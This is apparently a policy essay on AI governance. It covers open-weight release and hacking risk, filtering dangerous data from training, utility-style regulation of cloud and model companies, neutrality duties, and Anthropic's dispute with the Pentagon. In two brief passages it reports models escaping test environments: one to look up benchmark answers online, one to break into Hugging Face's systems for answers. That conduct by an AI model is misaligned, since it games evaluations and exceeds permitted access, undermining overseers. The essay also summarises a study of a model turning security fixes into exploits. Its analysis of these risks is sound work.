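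In that time the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but somebody still has to write each fix, test it and get it to users. Organisations without access to the restricted model can also use the time to turn on automatic updates, disconnect systems they don't need online and replace software that no longer gets fixes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to take such basic steps and to use AI in their defences.

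Publishing a fix for a security flaw can help attackers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 such fixes. The model identified the flaw each one repaired and built an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as a web page loaded. It succeeded against six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Finding flaws faster therefore helps less unless software makers also shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

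A head start also helps less outside computing. Software companies can repair a program in days, but the human body's vulnerability to a new pathogen has no quick fix. If an open-weight model gave real help in making such a pathogen, a six-month head start would do much less good.

### Whether attackers gain more than defenders

Some people who publish open models think open release helps defenders more than attackers. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this argument overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, he says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

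Zhipu argues that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software should also have advanced tools to defend themselves, and that restricted programmes leave them out. This is the strongest part of the defenders' case. Moonshot adds that open models can check old code that rarely gets a security review.

Low cost helps both defenders and attackers. AISI estimated that one run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At $1.19 a run, a volunteer can afford to test a program repeatedly, and a criminal can afford to try thousands of targets. V4-Pro got less far into the network than the other two models, but a criminal trying that many targets needs only a few successes.

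Delangue and Papadatos may both be right, but about different organisations. A large software company with good engineers and automatic updates can use a cheap model to improve its security within weeks. A hospital running old equipment gets little benefit from the same model, while its attackers get the full benefit. In that case, open release would help defence on average but leave the organisations that are slowest to update worse off.

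### Taking dangerous knowledge out before release

If safeguards added at the end of training are easy to remove, developers could instead try to leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They used automatic filters to remove text that could help someone make biological weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data. The filtering added less than one percent to the computing needed for training.

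The filtered models had much less knowledge of the removed subject and did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. Restoring that knowledge through further training was also far harder than undoing conventional safeguards, even with 300 million tokens of text on the subject. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the request, so filtering protects less against a user who already has the right documents or connects the model to a search tool.

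Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from training data, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*). This did less damage to the knowledge they wanted to keep than removing whole documents, and filtering became more effective as the models grew. The result is encouraging, although their largest models were much smaller than K3.

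Moonshot is the first large developer to report a comparison of this kind for hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed the model's hacking skills rising during training, although nobody had tried to teach them. It traced the rise to security material in two later stages of training and removed that material from both, while keeping ordinary programming tasks.

It then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control. A version trained without the removal succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released version on 81 percent, and the older K3 on 33.3 percent.

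So the removal had a small effect. Without it, the score would have risen by 57 points from one model to the next, and the removal reduced that rise by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. AISI's finding that the released model matches a frontier model from June also suggests that it kept plenty of skill.

This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because Moonshot started only after K3, the model K3.1 Pro is built on, had finished its first and largest stage of training. Hacking is probably also harder to filter out than biology. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen comes from a fairly distinct body of text, while finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as fixing it. A developer that removed everything useful to a hacker might end up with a model that programs poorly, and many customers pay for programming.

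### What openness does for safety

Some safety work is impossible without the weights. Researchers need them to see what happens inside a model while it produces an answer, and AISI says some of its own research depends on open-weight models. *Deep Ignorance* is another example, since it released its models so that other people could try to defeat the filtering.

Most of this research does not need the newest and largest open model. Restricting only the few models with the most dangerous capabilities would leave researchers many others. But outsiders studying behaviour found only in the largest models would have to rely on what the developer chose to tell them or let them test.

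Open release also makes outside scrutiny easier. Anyone can test an open-weight model without permission, and its developer can't cut off a critic's access or quietly replace the version under test. In August K3 drew criticism for breaking out of a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Outsiders also find faults in closed models through ordinary access, so open release mainly helps with tests that need the weights or that a developer would rather not allow.

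Open weights also avoid a single point of failure. A hospital that runs its own copy keeps working if the developer goes bankrupt, loses its network or withdraws the model, and its patients' data stays on its own machines. But if thousands of organisations run the same open model and someone finds a serious fault, each has to install the correction separately, and some won't, as with any other software.

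These benefits are strongest for models that are useful but not especially dangerous, which describes most open releases. For the few models with the most advanced hacking abilities, the case for delaying release by some months is too strong to dismiss on present evidence, because defenders do have a window and a two-week review uses almost none of it.

### How China and the United States weigh the matter

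China's government could stop its companies from publishing weights, so each release so far implies that officials found the risk acceptable. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that officials have not made a final choice. In his July speech, President Xi Jinping called for open source, but also for greater awareness of risk and for AI to stay secure and controllable. China's rules on generative AI also give equal emphasis to development and security.

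China would lose influence abroad if it ended open releases. Webster doubts that the Communist Party will end them out of fear that dissidents will use the models, as outside observers often expect, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to reach many people online in China without being traced. An attack on Chinese interests with a Chinese open-weight model seems more likely to make the Party end the releases. Zhipu's two-week delay and Moonshot's data removal suggest that companies are already trying to show restraint.

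A US Commerce Department agency concluded in 2024 that there was too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended monitoring the risks instead. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open models. Chinese progress has since revived the argument over restrictions. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) described heated disputes in Silicon Valley after Moonshot published K3's weights. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art. Yet the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly cover only certain closed models.

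The US government has less control than the Chinese government over the release of the most capable open-weight models. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model in early December was Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed frontier and three months behind K3.1 Pro. An American ban on publishing model weights would block models weaker than those anyone can already download from China. A ban on using Chinese models would restrict law-abiding American companies but wouldn't stop a criminal abroad.

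## Utility regulation and the natural monopoly argument

Unlike publishing a model's weights, utility regulation leaves a private company in control of who uses the model, but it attaches legal duties to that control. The idea has very different supporters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he sees a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water. *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025), an article in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, compares the models themselves to electric infrastructure.

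American legislatures and courts never had a checklist for what counts as a utility. They reasoned by resemblance, and over the years they applied utility law to railways, banks and telephone networks, but also to wharves, grain elevators and the blacksmiths who shod horses. According to Sitaraman's *AI as a Public Utility* (2026), most of these businesses supplied an input that many other activities needed, in markets where competition worked badly. The input was usually a service, which gave the provider power over customers because they couldn't trade it among themselves as they could goods.

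Competition can work badly for several reasons. In a natural monopoly, one firm can serve the whole market at lower total cost than several could. Some services become more valuable as more people join, which favours the largest firm. High switching costs can also keep customers with one supplier even when others are available. A company can therefore be a candidate for utility regulation without being a natural monopoly.

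Antitrust law, the general law against abuse of market power, mostly applies after harm has occurred. If a cloud company overcharged a start-up that competed with its own model, someone would have to prove in court that the company had market power and had misused it, and by then the start-up might have gone out of business. A utility rule would ban the overcharge in advance for every company in the sector, including those that had done nothing wrong. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules set in advance, and warn that waiting gives AI companies time to entrench their economic and political power. Under utility regulation, unlike public supply, private investors still own the company.

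### The tools

| Tool | Where governments have used it | What a cloud company would have to do | What a model company would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence or charter | Banks | Get permission to rent out computing, and keep to the conditions | Get permission to sell access to a model, and keep to the conditions |
| Price control | Electricity | Justify its rental prices by its costs | Justify its subscription and API prices by its costs |
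| Separation of business lines | Railways, which a 1906 law barred from owning coal mines | Give up its models and applications | Give up applications that compete with its customers' |
| Interconnection | Telephone networks | Let customers move data and work between clouds | Accept requests in a common format, so that applications can switch models |
| Universal service | Post and telephones | Offer capacity in places that are unprofitable to serve | Offer a basic plan that everyone can afford |

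Most utility laws also contain a neutrality duty, a rule that a provider must serve similar customers on similar terms.

Price control needs the most machinery. In American electricity regulation, a state commission works out how much revenue the company needs in a year, roughly

R = O + D + s × B,

where O is operating costs and taxes, D is depreciation, B is the value of the plant that the company has not yet written off, and s is the return the commission allows on it. A company with $3 billion of operating costs, $2 billion of depreciation and $10 billion of plant, with an allowed return of 10 percent, could collect $6 billion from its customers.

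Interconnection has a good record in telephones. For decades AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, fought customers who attached other companies' equipment to its lines. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled, in a case about a device called the Carterfone, that AT&T could not discriminate against such equipment. Ramzanali (2026), in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, told a Senate subcommittee that people credit the decision with enabling the answering machine, the fax machine and the modem. But Congress had created the FCC in 1934, so AT&T kept a harmful restriction for 34 years while the FCC regulated it.

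### A blueprint for the cloud

Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at a Vanderbilt University centre, has drafted a federal law for cloud companies. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) puts Amazon's share of the cloud market at 31 percent at the end of 2024, Microsoft's at 24 percent and Google's at 11 percent. Their combined 66 percent makes the cloud about as concentrated as American air travel, where the top three companies have 63 percent, and much more concentrated than banking, where the top three have 35 percent.

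The case for regulation rests on more than market share. The big cloud companies also invest in their customers and compete with them. American competition officials found that one of them had put a start-up's order for scarce chips behind the needs of a large AI partner. Switching providers can also be expensive. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* gives the example of a developer who starts on Amazon's cloud with free credits and builds an application with Amazon's own tools. The developer then wants to offer models that Amazon doesn't have built in, but Amazon charges for moving data out, even though moving it in was free.

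The blueprint has six measures. Three are about competition:

- **Separation.** A company that rents out servers, and the basic software for using them, could not also own AI models, AI applications or finished software that depend on them. Amazon and a separated AWS could share no staff or directors.
- **Neutrality.** The rules would ban practices such as private volume discounts, free credits and exit fees.
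- **Portability and interoperability.** Customers could take their data out without charge and run connected work on several clouds at once. An agency would decide which products the second duty covered.

The other three are about security. The government would designate the cloud as critical infrastructure, foreign adversaries could not own 25 percent or more of a provider, and providers would have to verify foreign customers' identities.

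Ramzanali's blueprint uses tools from utility regulation to make competition work, and does not assume that one company should have a monopoly. It contains no price control and no licence to operate. Separation need not ruin shareholders, since they would own shares in both companies, and some analysts think the parts would be worth more apart.

The rule's weakest point is its exemption for private clouds, which companies build for their own use. Google could not both rent out servers and develop models, but Meta could keep training models in its own data centres. A company could therefore escape the rule by not renting out servers, which would leave start-ups with fewer suppliers. Amazon seems unlikely to do this because it earns most of its operating profit from the cloud. It is more plausible for a model developer that has spare capacity and is deciding whether to rent it out.

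### A federal charter for AI companies

In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, makes a much wider proposal that would require every AI company to have a federal charter to do business in the United States. The proposal combines the constant supervision and separation of business lines found in bank charters with the pre-release testing the government requires for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons.

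A chartered company could not belong to one of the big technology platforms, use commercial tracking to collect data, or deploy a model that might escape human control or help build weapons of mass destruction. The government could shut down companies that broke the terms of their charters, and executives could face criminal penalties for reckless or repeated offences. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) adds that unions and public-interest representatives would have seats on company boards.

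A charter is a strong tool because the company has to comply to stay in business, whereas a large company may treat a fine as a business expense. But Jayapal's framework covers chatbot design, art theft, surveillance pricing and catastrophic risk with the same permit. A regulator would have to decide whether a company that mishandles a health insurance claim should lose the right to operate, and might hesitate to use so drastic a penalty. Small companies would also need a charter. And a regulator could not use a charter to recall open weights that people had already downloaded.

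Jayapal expects the charter to let alternative developers emerge. So this proposal, like Ramzanali's, is meant to create more competitors, while the natural monopoly argument supports having fewer.

### The case that one firm would be cheaper

Suppose that training a model costs $4 billion, each unit of service costs $1 to produce, and customers want 2 billion units. A single firm spends $4 billion on training and $2 billion on service, so its average cost is $3 a unit. If four firms each train their own model and sell 500 million units, each firm spends $8 a unit on training and its average cost is $9. Together, the four firms spend $18 billion to supply the same number of units that a single firm supplies for $6 billion.

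With n equal firms, a training cost of F and total demand of Q, duplication adds

(n − 1) × F / Q

to the cost of each unit, which here is 3 × 4 / 2, or $6.

This arithmetic supports utility regulation only with some further premises:

1. Training makes up a large part of the cost of serving the market.
2. One model would suit customers about as well as four.
3. Rivalry produces no benefit large enough to repay the extra training.
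4. A single firm would charge far more than its costs if nobody stopped it.
5. A regulator could bring the price down without doing more damage than it prevented.

The premise that a monopolist would overcharge is easy to accept. In the example, a monopolist could charge $8.99 and still undercut four rivals that had to cover their costs. Customers would then pay almost as much as before, and the monopolist would keep the saving as profit.

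The natural monopoly argument owes much of its appeal to electricity. The Flaw's *Overcharged* (2026) recounts how the first American power companies competed by stringing duplicate wires across the same cities. A second wire to the same house carries the same electricity, so the duplication was almost pure waste. It is much less clear whether a second frontier model is equally wasteful.

### Whether the premises hold for models

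The size of the saving depends on how much people use AI. If demand in the example rises tenfold to 20 billion units, the average cost is $1.20 with one firm and $1.80 with four, so the saving shrinks from $6 to 60 cents per unit. The saving stays large only if training costs grow about as fast as demand.

As a rough guide to the real proportions, Epoch AI estimates that training took about 60 percent of what Anthropic spent on training and inference in 2025. If four firms with that split merged and trained only once, they would save about 45 percent of their combined spending, which is a large saving but smaller than the two-thirds in the invented example. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's operating loss was only about 3 percent of its revenue, even though it had several strong rivals. The market may well have room for more than one firm that covers its costs, even if a single firm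 would be cheaper.

The assumption that one model would suit everybody is weaker. Windsurf, a coding application, ran on Anthropic's models among others, and the developer in the Vanderbilt example wanted to offer customers models from three companies. Models differ in what they do well and what their developers allow. Customers may also want a second supplier in case the first has an outage or withdraws a version. If a monopolist had to train two models to satisfy everyone, its average cost in the example would rise from $3 to $5. It could reduce that cost by adapting one model for several purposes, so differences between customers weaken the natural monopoly argument but do not defeat it.

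Rivalry may also speed up progress. Suppose each training project has an independent 30 percent chance of producing an important advance. Four projects together then have a 76 percent chance. The three extra projects cost $12 billion and raise the chance by 46 percentage points, so they pay for themselves if the advance is worth more than about $26 billion to society. A monopolist could run four projects, but it would spend the same $16 billion on training and lose its cost advantage.

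Assuming that rival laboratories work independently overstates the benefits of competition, because real laboratories hire each other's staff and often try the same ideas. But a monopolist has less reason to release a better product while customers have nowhere else to go. *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (Frazier, 2026) uses the telegraph company Western Union as a warning. In the 1880s, an American customer paid 38 cents to send ten words, while an English customer paid 25 cents for twenty. Frazier attributes the lower English price to competition in Europe, but the British Post Office had taken over the country's telegraph companies in 1870, so the comparison is between a private monopoly and a state one. It is good evidence that an unregulated monopoly can serve customers badly, but it provides no evidence that several rivals would have done better.

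For frontier models, the natural monopoly argument identifies a real saving but doesn't show that the saving exceeds what customers would lose. Narechania and Sitaraman give the argument more weight, saying that machine learning has natural monopoly characteristics even under a narrow economic definition. Their case for regulation would hold without this argument because it also rests on lock-in and conflicts of interest.

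### Which layers look like utilities

Chips have the fewest suppliers but are the worst fit for utility law. They are goods, which buyers can store and resell, and the main companies are in three countries, so no single regulator could set terms for all of them.

The case for utility regulation is stronger for the cloud, a service that most AI companies need and customers find hard to leave. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* bases its argument on high entry barriers and economies of scale, and notes that one very large data centre can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. That test is too broad, because a car factory can cost as much and few people want to regulate cars as a utility. The difficulty of switching is a better reason. It supports rules on portability and separation, but not a protected monopoly, since at least three large companies already provide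 the service.

Models are harder to classify as natural monopolies. Thousands of applications depend on them, but a customer who dislikes one developer's terms can often switch to another developer or to a company that hosts an open-weight model. Switching is harder when an application is built closely around one model, because it may have to be rewritten. A common format for requests would make switching easier and would cost far less than price control. Most applications have too many competitors to qualify as natural monopolies.

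These answers could change quickly. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* describes how telephone calls and television needed separate networks until digital technology let either network carry both. This made it technically possible for companies that had been secure in their own markets to enter each other's, and Congress rewrote the law in 1996 to allow it. A utility designation for AI should therefore expire after a few years unless the regulator can show that customers still lack a real choice.

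### When the regulator protects the incumbents

Airlines are the standard example of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states and what they could charge. According to *Should our federal government regulate artificial intelligence?* (2026), an editorial in the Ohio newspaper The Vindicator, the board approved no new trunk carriers (large long-distance airlines) in 40 years. Congress began dismantling the system in 1978.

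Established companies can capture a regulator without bribery because they deal with it every week and supply most of its information, while potential entrants have no lobbyists. AI developers would have similar advantages, plus technical knowledge that few officials can match.

Sitaraman replies that utility law was always partly meant to help industries develop, so a benefit to companies isn't proof of capture. This is a fair point, but it hardly excuses four decades without a major new airline. A better answer is to give regulators fewer favours to grant. The Civil Aeronautics Board's most valuable favour to airlines was keeping competitors out. Ramzanali's blueprint gives no agency that power, because anyone may open a cloud company. Jayapal's charter does, so it is far more exposed to the same kind of capture. Congress could reduce the danger by entitling every applicant that meets published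 standards to a charter within a fixed time.

Removing the regulator does not guarantee open competition either. The three largest US airlines have 63 percent of the market almost half a century after deregulation. Frazier, who opposes heavy regulation, also thinks capture is easier in a market with few companies, so an unregulated AI oligopoly could capture officials too.

Frazier also worries that rules can keep a technology from changing. Regulators tend to judge a new risk more harshly than a familiar one, so they may delay a product that is safer than those already on sale. A developer might keep an older training method because the regulator understands it. This objection applies mainly to rules that require approval before release. A rule that lets customers take their data elsewhere doesn't have this effect because it doesn't restrict how the model is designed.

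### Guaranteed returns and overbuilding

The American economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson identified another problem in 1962. If a regulator lets a company earn more on its plant than the company pays for capital, the company gains by owning more plant than it needs. In the price formula above, let r be the cost of capital. The extra profit is then

(s − r) × B,

which rises with B. If a company raises money at 7 percent and the regulator allows 10 percent, a $1 billion data centre adds $30 million a year to profit, even if it does nothing that better software couldn't have done more cheaply.

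Groundwork Collaborative's *Gridlocked* (2026) similarly argues that current regulation of American electricity rewards inefficient building. Utilities asked for a record $31 billion in rate increases in 2025. This is some evidence for the argument, but companies don't always get what they request, and some of the new plant is for data centres that need the power.

The danger of overbuilding could be greater in AI, where capital spending is enormous and the equipment wears out quickly. Ramzanali told the Senate that AI companies are overinvesting now, without any guaranteed return, so regulation is not the only cause of overbuilding. But regulation would change who pays for it. If an unregulated company builds too many data centres, its investors and lenders lose money first. Under cost-based price control, the company could add the unneeded data centres to its rate base, B, and charge customers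 for them.

A regulator can refuse to count wasteful investment, but it has to know which investment is wasteful. It can instead cap the price for several years and let the company keep whatever it saves. That removes much of the reward for overbuilding, but it also gives the company a reason to cut quality. Quality cuts are easier to hide in an AI model than in an electricity supply, because customers may need benchmarks to detect a worse model but notice a power cut immediately.

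None of this counts against the cloud blueprint, because it guarantees no returns.

### Bidding for the right to serve

Harold Demsetz, another American economist, asked in 1968 why a natural monopoly needs a price regulator. A government could instead auction the right to serve the market, awarding it to the company that promised customers the lowest price. In the invented example, bidders would push the price down to about $3 a unit, as long as there were enough of them and they didn't collude. One firm would train one model, customers would get the saving, and no official would have to inspect the firm's accounts.

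The idea works best when the product is simple enough for a contract to describe. A city can specify how often a company must collect the rubbish, but a contract for frontier AI would have to specify how good the model must be in three years, and nobody knows what models will be able to do by then. A vague contract can let the winner's quality slip, while an exact one may leave the government stuck with a product that has fallen far behind.

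The next auction would also be less competitive than the first. The winner would have the data centres, the experienced staff and years of information about how customers use the model, while the losers might have left the business. A government could require the winner to hand over its weights at the end of its term, but would have to pay for them or accept higher bids at the start.

Bidding makes more sense for a narrower service. A government could publish specifications for hosting a particular open-weight model for its schools and let cloud companies compete for a two-year contract. The model would be the same whoever won, and the government could easily hire another company if the service was poor.

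### Setting a price for a product that keeps changing

A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same product whichever power station supplies it and whatever the year, but AI has no such unit. Developers usually charge API customers by the token, but one model may use ten times as many tokens as another for the same task. A cap on the price per token would therefore reward developers whose models use more tokens. A cap on the price per task would require the regulator to define a task and decide whether the model had done it properly.

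Costs are also hard to establish. Google assumes that servers last six years, which would make depreciation on $12 billion of equipment $2 billion a year. If the equipment were out of date after four years, the right figure would be $3 billion. A regulator that chose four years over six would therefore have customers pay 50% more in annual depreciation for the same servers. It would also have to decide whether to count the cost of failed training experiments, since they may have taught the company something that made the next model possible.

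Utility-style rate review may also be too slow for frontier AI. American electricity commissions often take most of a year to decide a request for higher rates. DeepSeek raised its prices in August with a single announcement, and a developer might replace a model before a commission finished reviewing such a change.

Supporters of utility regulation can answer that most of their tools don't involve setting prices. Narechania and Sitaraman's point that the industry's structure is stable supports this answer, since an official can decide whether a cloud company should own a model developer without knowing what next year's model will cost. The difficulty of price control is therefore a much more serious problem for anyone who wants a protected AI monopoly than for Ramzanali.

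### Safety duties would have to come from elsewhere

Ordinary utility law mainly covers price, reliability and fair treatment. A provider could meet all these duties and still supply a model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computer systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a model with deliberately reduced safeguards had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers. A commission that reviewed OpenAI's prices would have had no reason to examine how the company ran that test.

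Some goals of utility regulation conflict with safety. Continuous service is normally desirable, but the developer of a dangerous model may need to withdraw it within hours. A duty to serve every customer also makes it harder to refuse suspicious ones. Price control, however, could help fund safety testing. If the regulator counted testing as a legitimate cost, the company could recover the money from its customers, and no rival could undercut a protected monopoly by skipping the tests.

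Ramzanali's own proposals show the gap between utility regulation and oversight of AI models. The 2025 blueprint would make cloud companies check who their foreign customers are, but would drop a proposed duty to report the training of large AI models. In the 2026 testimony, after the Hugging Face incident, Ramzanali asked for mandatory government testing of models before release, separate from the utility rules. The testing requirement would cover both open-weight and closed models, with different remedies for each, and could not amount to a ban on open weights.

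Aviation suggests that safety can be regulated separately from prices and market entry. When Congress closed the Civil Aeronautics Board in the 1980s, the Federal Aviation Administration went on setting safety rules for aircraft and pilots. The United States could likewise require safety tests for AI without controlling prices or entry. Jayapal would put safety and market structure into one charter, giving the regulator a single powerful penalty but requiring it to do two very different jobs well. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create a new expert agency instead of extending laws written for other industries. Such an agency would need people who can audit a data centre's accounts and people who can tell whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and the second group is much harder to hire on a government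 salary.

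## The duty to serve everyone and the case for restricting access

The neutrality duty conflicts with safety more directly than any other utility tool. It requires a provider to offer similar terms to similar customers, and Sitaraman lists favouritism between similar users among the abuses that utility law tries to prevent. The duty to serve goes further and requires the provider to accept every lawful customer who can pay. A model company could satisfy a neutrality duty by refusing everyone's requests for help with autonomous weapons, but under a duty to serve it would have to help any customer whose weapon was legal.

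The effect of a duty to serve everyone depends largely on which differences between customers justify different terms. Charging customers different prices is often harmless, for instance when a large order costs less per unit to serve. It does more damage when the developer also sells its own application. Suppose the developer charges outside coding tools $10 for the tokens an average user needs in a month, and sells its own coding tool for $8 a month. An outside tool that matched that price would lose $2 a month on the average user, even if it had no other costs.

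A developer can also discriminate against a rival by refusing to supply it, slowing its service or making it wait for new models. Or it can discriminate by intended use. Few people would object if a developer helped a hospital look for weaknesses in the hospital's own network but refused to help a stranger probe the same network.

### How a model company can pick winners

In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) propose a neutrality duty for companies that sell access to models. They are concerned that a developer often supplies application companies while competing with them or investing in their competitors. OpenAI's start-up fund, for example, has invested in Harvey, a legal technology company that uses OpenAI's models among others. They show that OpenAI has a reason to favour Harvey over other legal start-ups and that no current law stops it, but they don't show that it has done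 so.

One objection to a duty to serve everyone is that no developer leads for long enough to abuse its position. OpenAI received half of the spending on model APIs at the end of 2023, but by 2025 Anthropic led with 40 percent and OpenAI had 27 percent. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a "serial monopoly", in which one temporary leader follows another, may be worse for application companies than an ordinary monopoly. A start-up that can't get the best model for three months may lose customers permanently. That seems plausible for coding tools, whose users switch easily, but less so for hospital software, which is sold on long contracts.

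Their draft law would ban "unjust or unreasonable" discrimination between similar customers in price, access, speed, reliability and available versions of a model. The developer's own applications would count as customers. It could still offer faster service at a higher price, provided that similar customers could buy it on the same terms. Four practices would be illegal in any case:

- making customers buy an unrelated product to get the model;
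- giving affiliated companies first claim on scarce computing;
- charging customers for switching models or using several at once;
- using a customer's confidential business information to compete with it.

Developers would also have to publish their prices, their policies on service quality and their grounds for refusing service.

The draft has no size threshold, so a small company selling access to a specialised model would have the same duties as OpenAI. This is hard to justify when the argument for the duties is based on market power.

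### An application that competes with its supplier

The main case study in *AI Neutrality* is Windsurf, a coding application that let users choose between models but defaulted to one based on Claude. By April 2025 it had annualised revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for $3 billion. The press reported a deal in early May. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose direct access to some Claude models.

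A spokesperson said Anthropic was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had a competing product, Claude Code. Some frustrated users left Windsurf for other coding tools. OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition, another coding company, bought the rest.

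Ramzanali and Rajan's rule would probably have prevented the cutoff, as they conclude, but a court would first have had to decide whether Windsurf was still similar to other coding tools once it seemed about to join OpenAI, a rival laboratory. Anthropic could argue that OpenAI would then be able to collect Claude's answers in bulk and train its own models on them. A contract banning that use, backed by audits, would address this risk with less disruption than a cutoff.

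The capacity argument is easier to test. If computing capacity was short, a neutral developer would have cut every coding tool's access by the same proportion, including Claude Code's, rather than single out the customer that a competitor wanted to buy.

Still, Claude was not indispensable to Windsurf, which now offers more than 20 models from several developers. Most of the harm came from having only five days to adjust. A compulsory notice period of several months would have prevented much of that harm and still let Anthropic stop supplying a competitor. It would also interfere far less with Anthropic's business than a permanent duty to supply.

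The same problem can arise one step further down the supply chain. In January 2026 Anthropic reportedly restricted xAI's use of Claude through the coding application Cursor. xAI could fall back on its own Grok models, but Cursor was in a more awkward position because Anthropic had decided which of Cursor's customers could have the full product.

### A dangerous model for chosen defenders

Restricted release lies between keeping a model inside the laboratory and selling it to everyone. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for Claude Mythos Preview, is an example. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic briefed senior officials before letting anyone outside the company use Mythos, and later gave access to government partners. The court also says Anthropic put substantial resources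 into securing critical software, at no cost to its national security customers. According to news reports that the court cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began using the model.

A neutrality duty need not forbid such a programme, because a company repairing software that millions of people use is in a different position from an anonymous customer. The difficulty arises when only one of two security companies selling the same service gets access. That company can find flaws that its competitor can't, and may win its competitor's customers as a result.

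Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic, and any sensible list of companies to protect first would include some of them. Yet the draft in *AI Neutrality* also bans a developer from favouring its investors when computing is scarce, and it makes no exception for limited releases. Anthropic would have to argue that the excluded companies were not similar to the chosen ones, or that the preference was reasonable.

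A developer could publish its criteria for access and admit anyone who maintains widely used software, can fix flaws quickly and can keep the model secure. Volunteers who maintain open-source programs could then qualify, which would partly answer Zhipu's complaint that restricted programmes leave them out. The restriction should also expire once anyone can download an open-weight model of similar ability, which may take only months. After that, keeping a security company out protects very little and mostly benefits its competitors.

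### A customer that wants no limits

The Pentagon objected to limits on how it could use a model it had already bought. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or block a forbidden use.

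In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for terms that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which would treat the company as essential to national security, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

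Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He then formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws, which is why two courts have ruled on the dispute.

Commercial customers had stricter terms than the Pentagon, so none of this was discrimination against it. The Pentagon wanted something closer to a duty to serve. Thayer (2026) argues for this in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He says a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but a supplier of mission-critical AI creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses. The argument is strongest when the military has only one possible supplier, but Hegseth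 had told Anthropic that he had many others to choose from.

#### Two rulings

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California district court ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit that definition. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are hard to inspect. The government's behaviour also fitted poorly with a real fear of sabotage. The day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Anthropic about the contract, saying "we are very close here", and agencies later discussed using Mythos. She accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI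 from anyone it liked, but held that it could not impose these sanctions.

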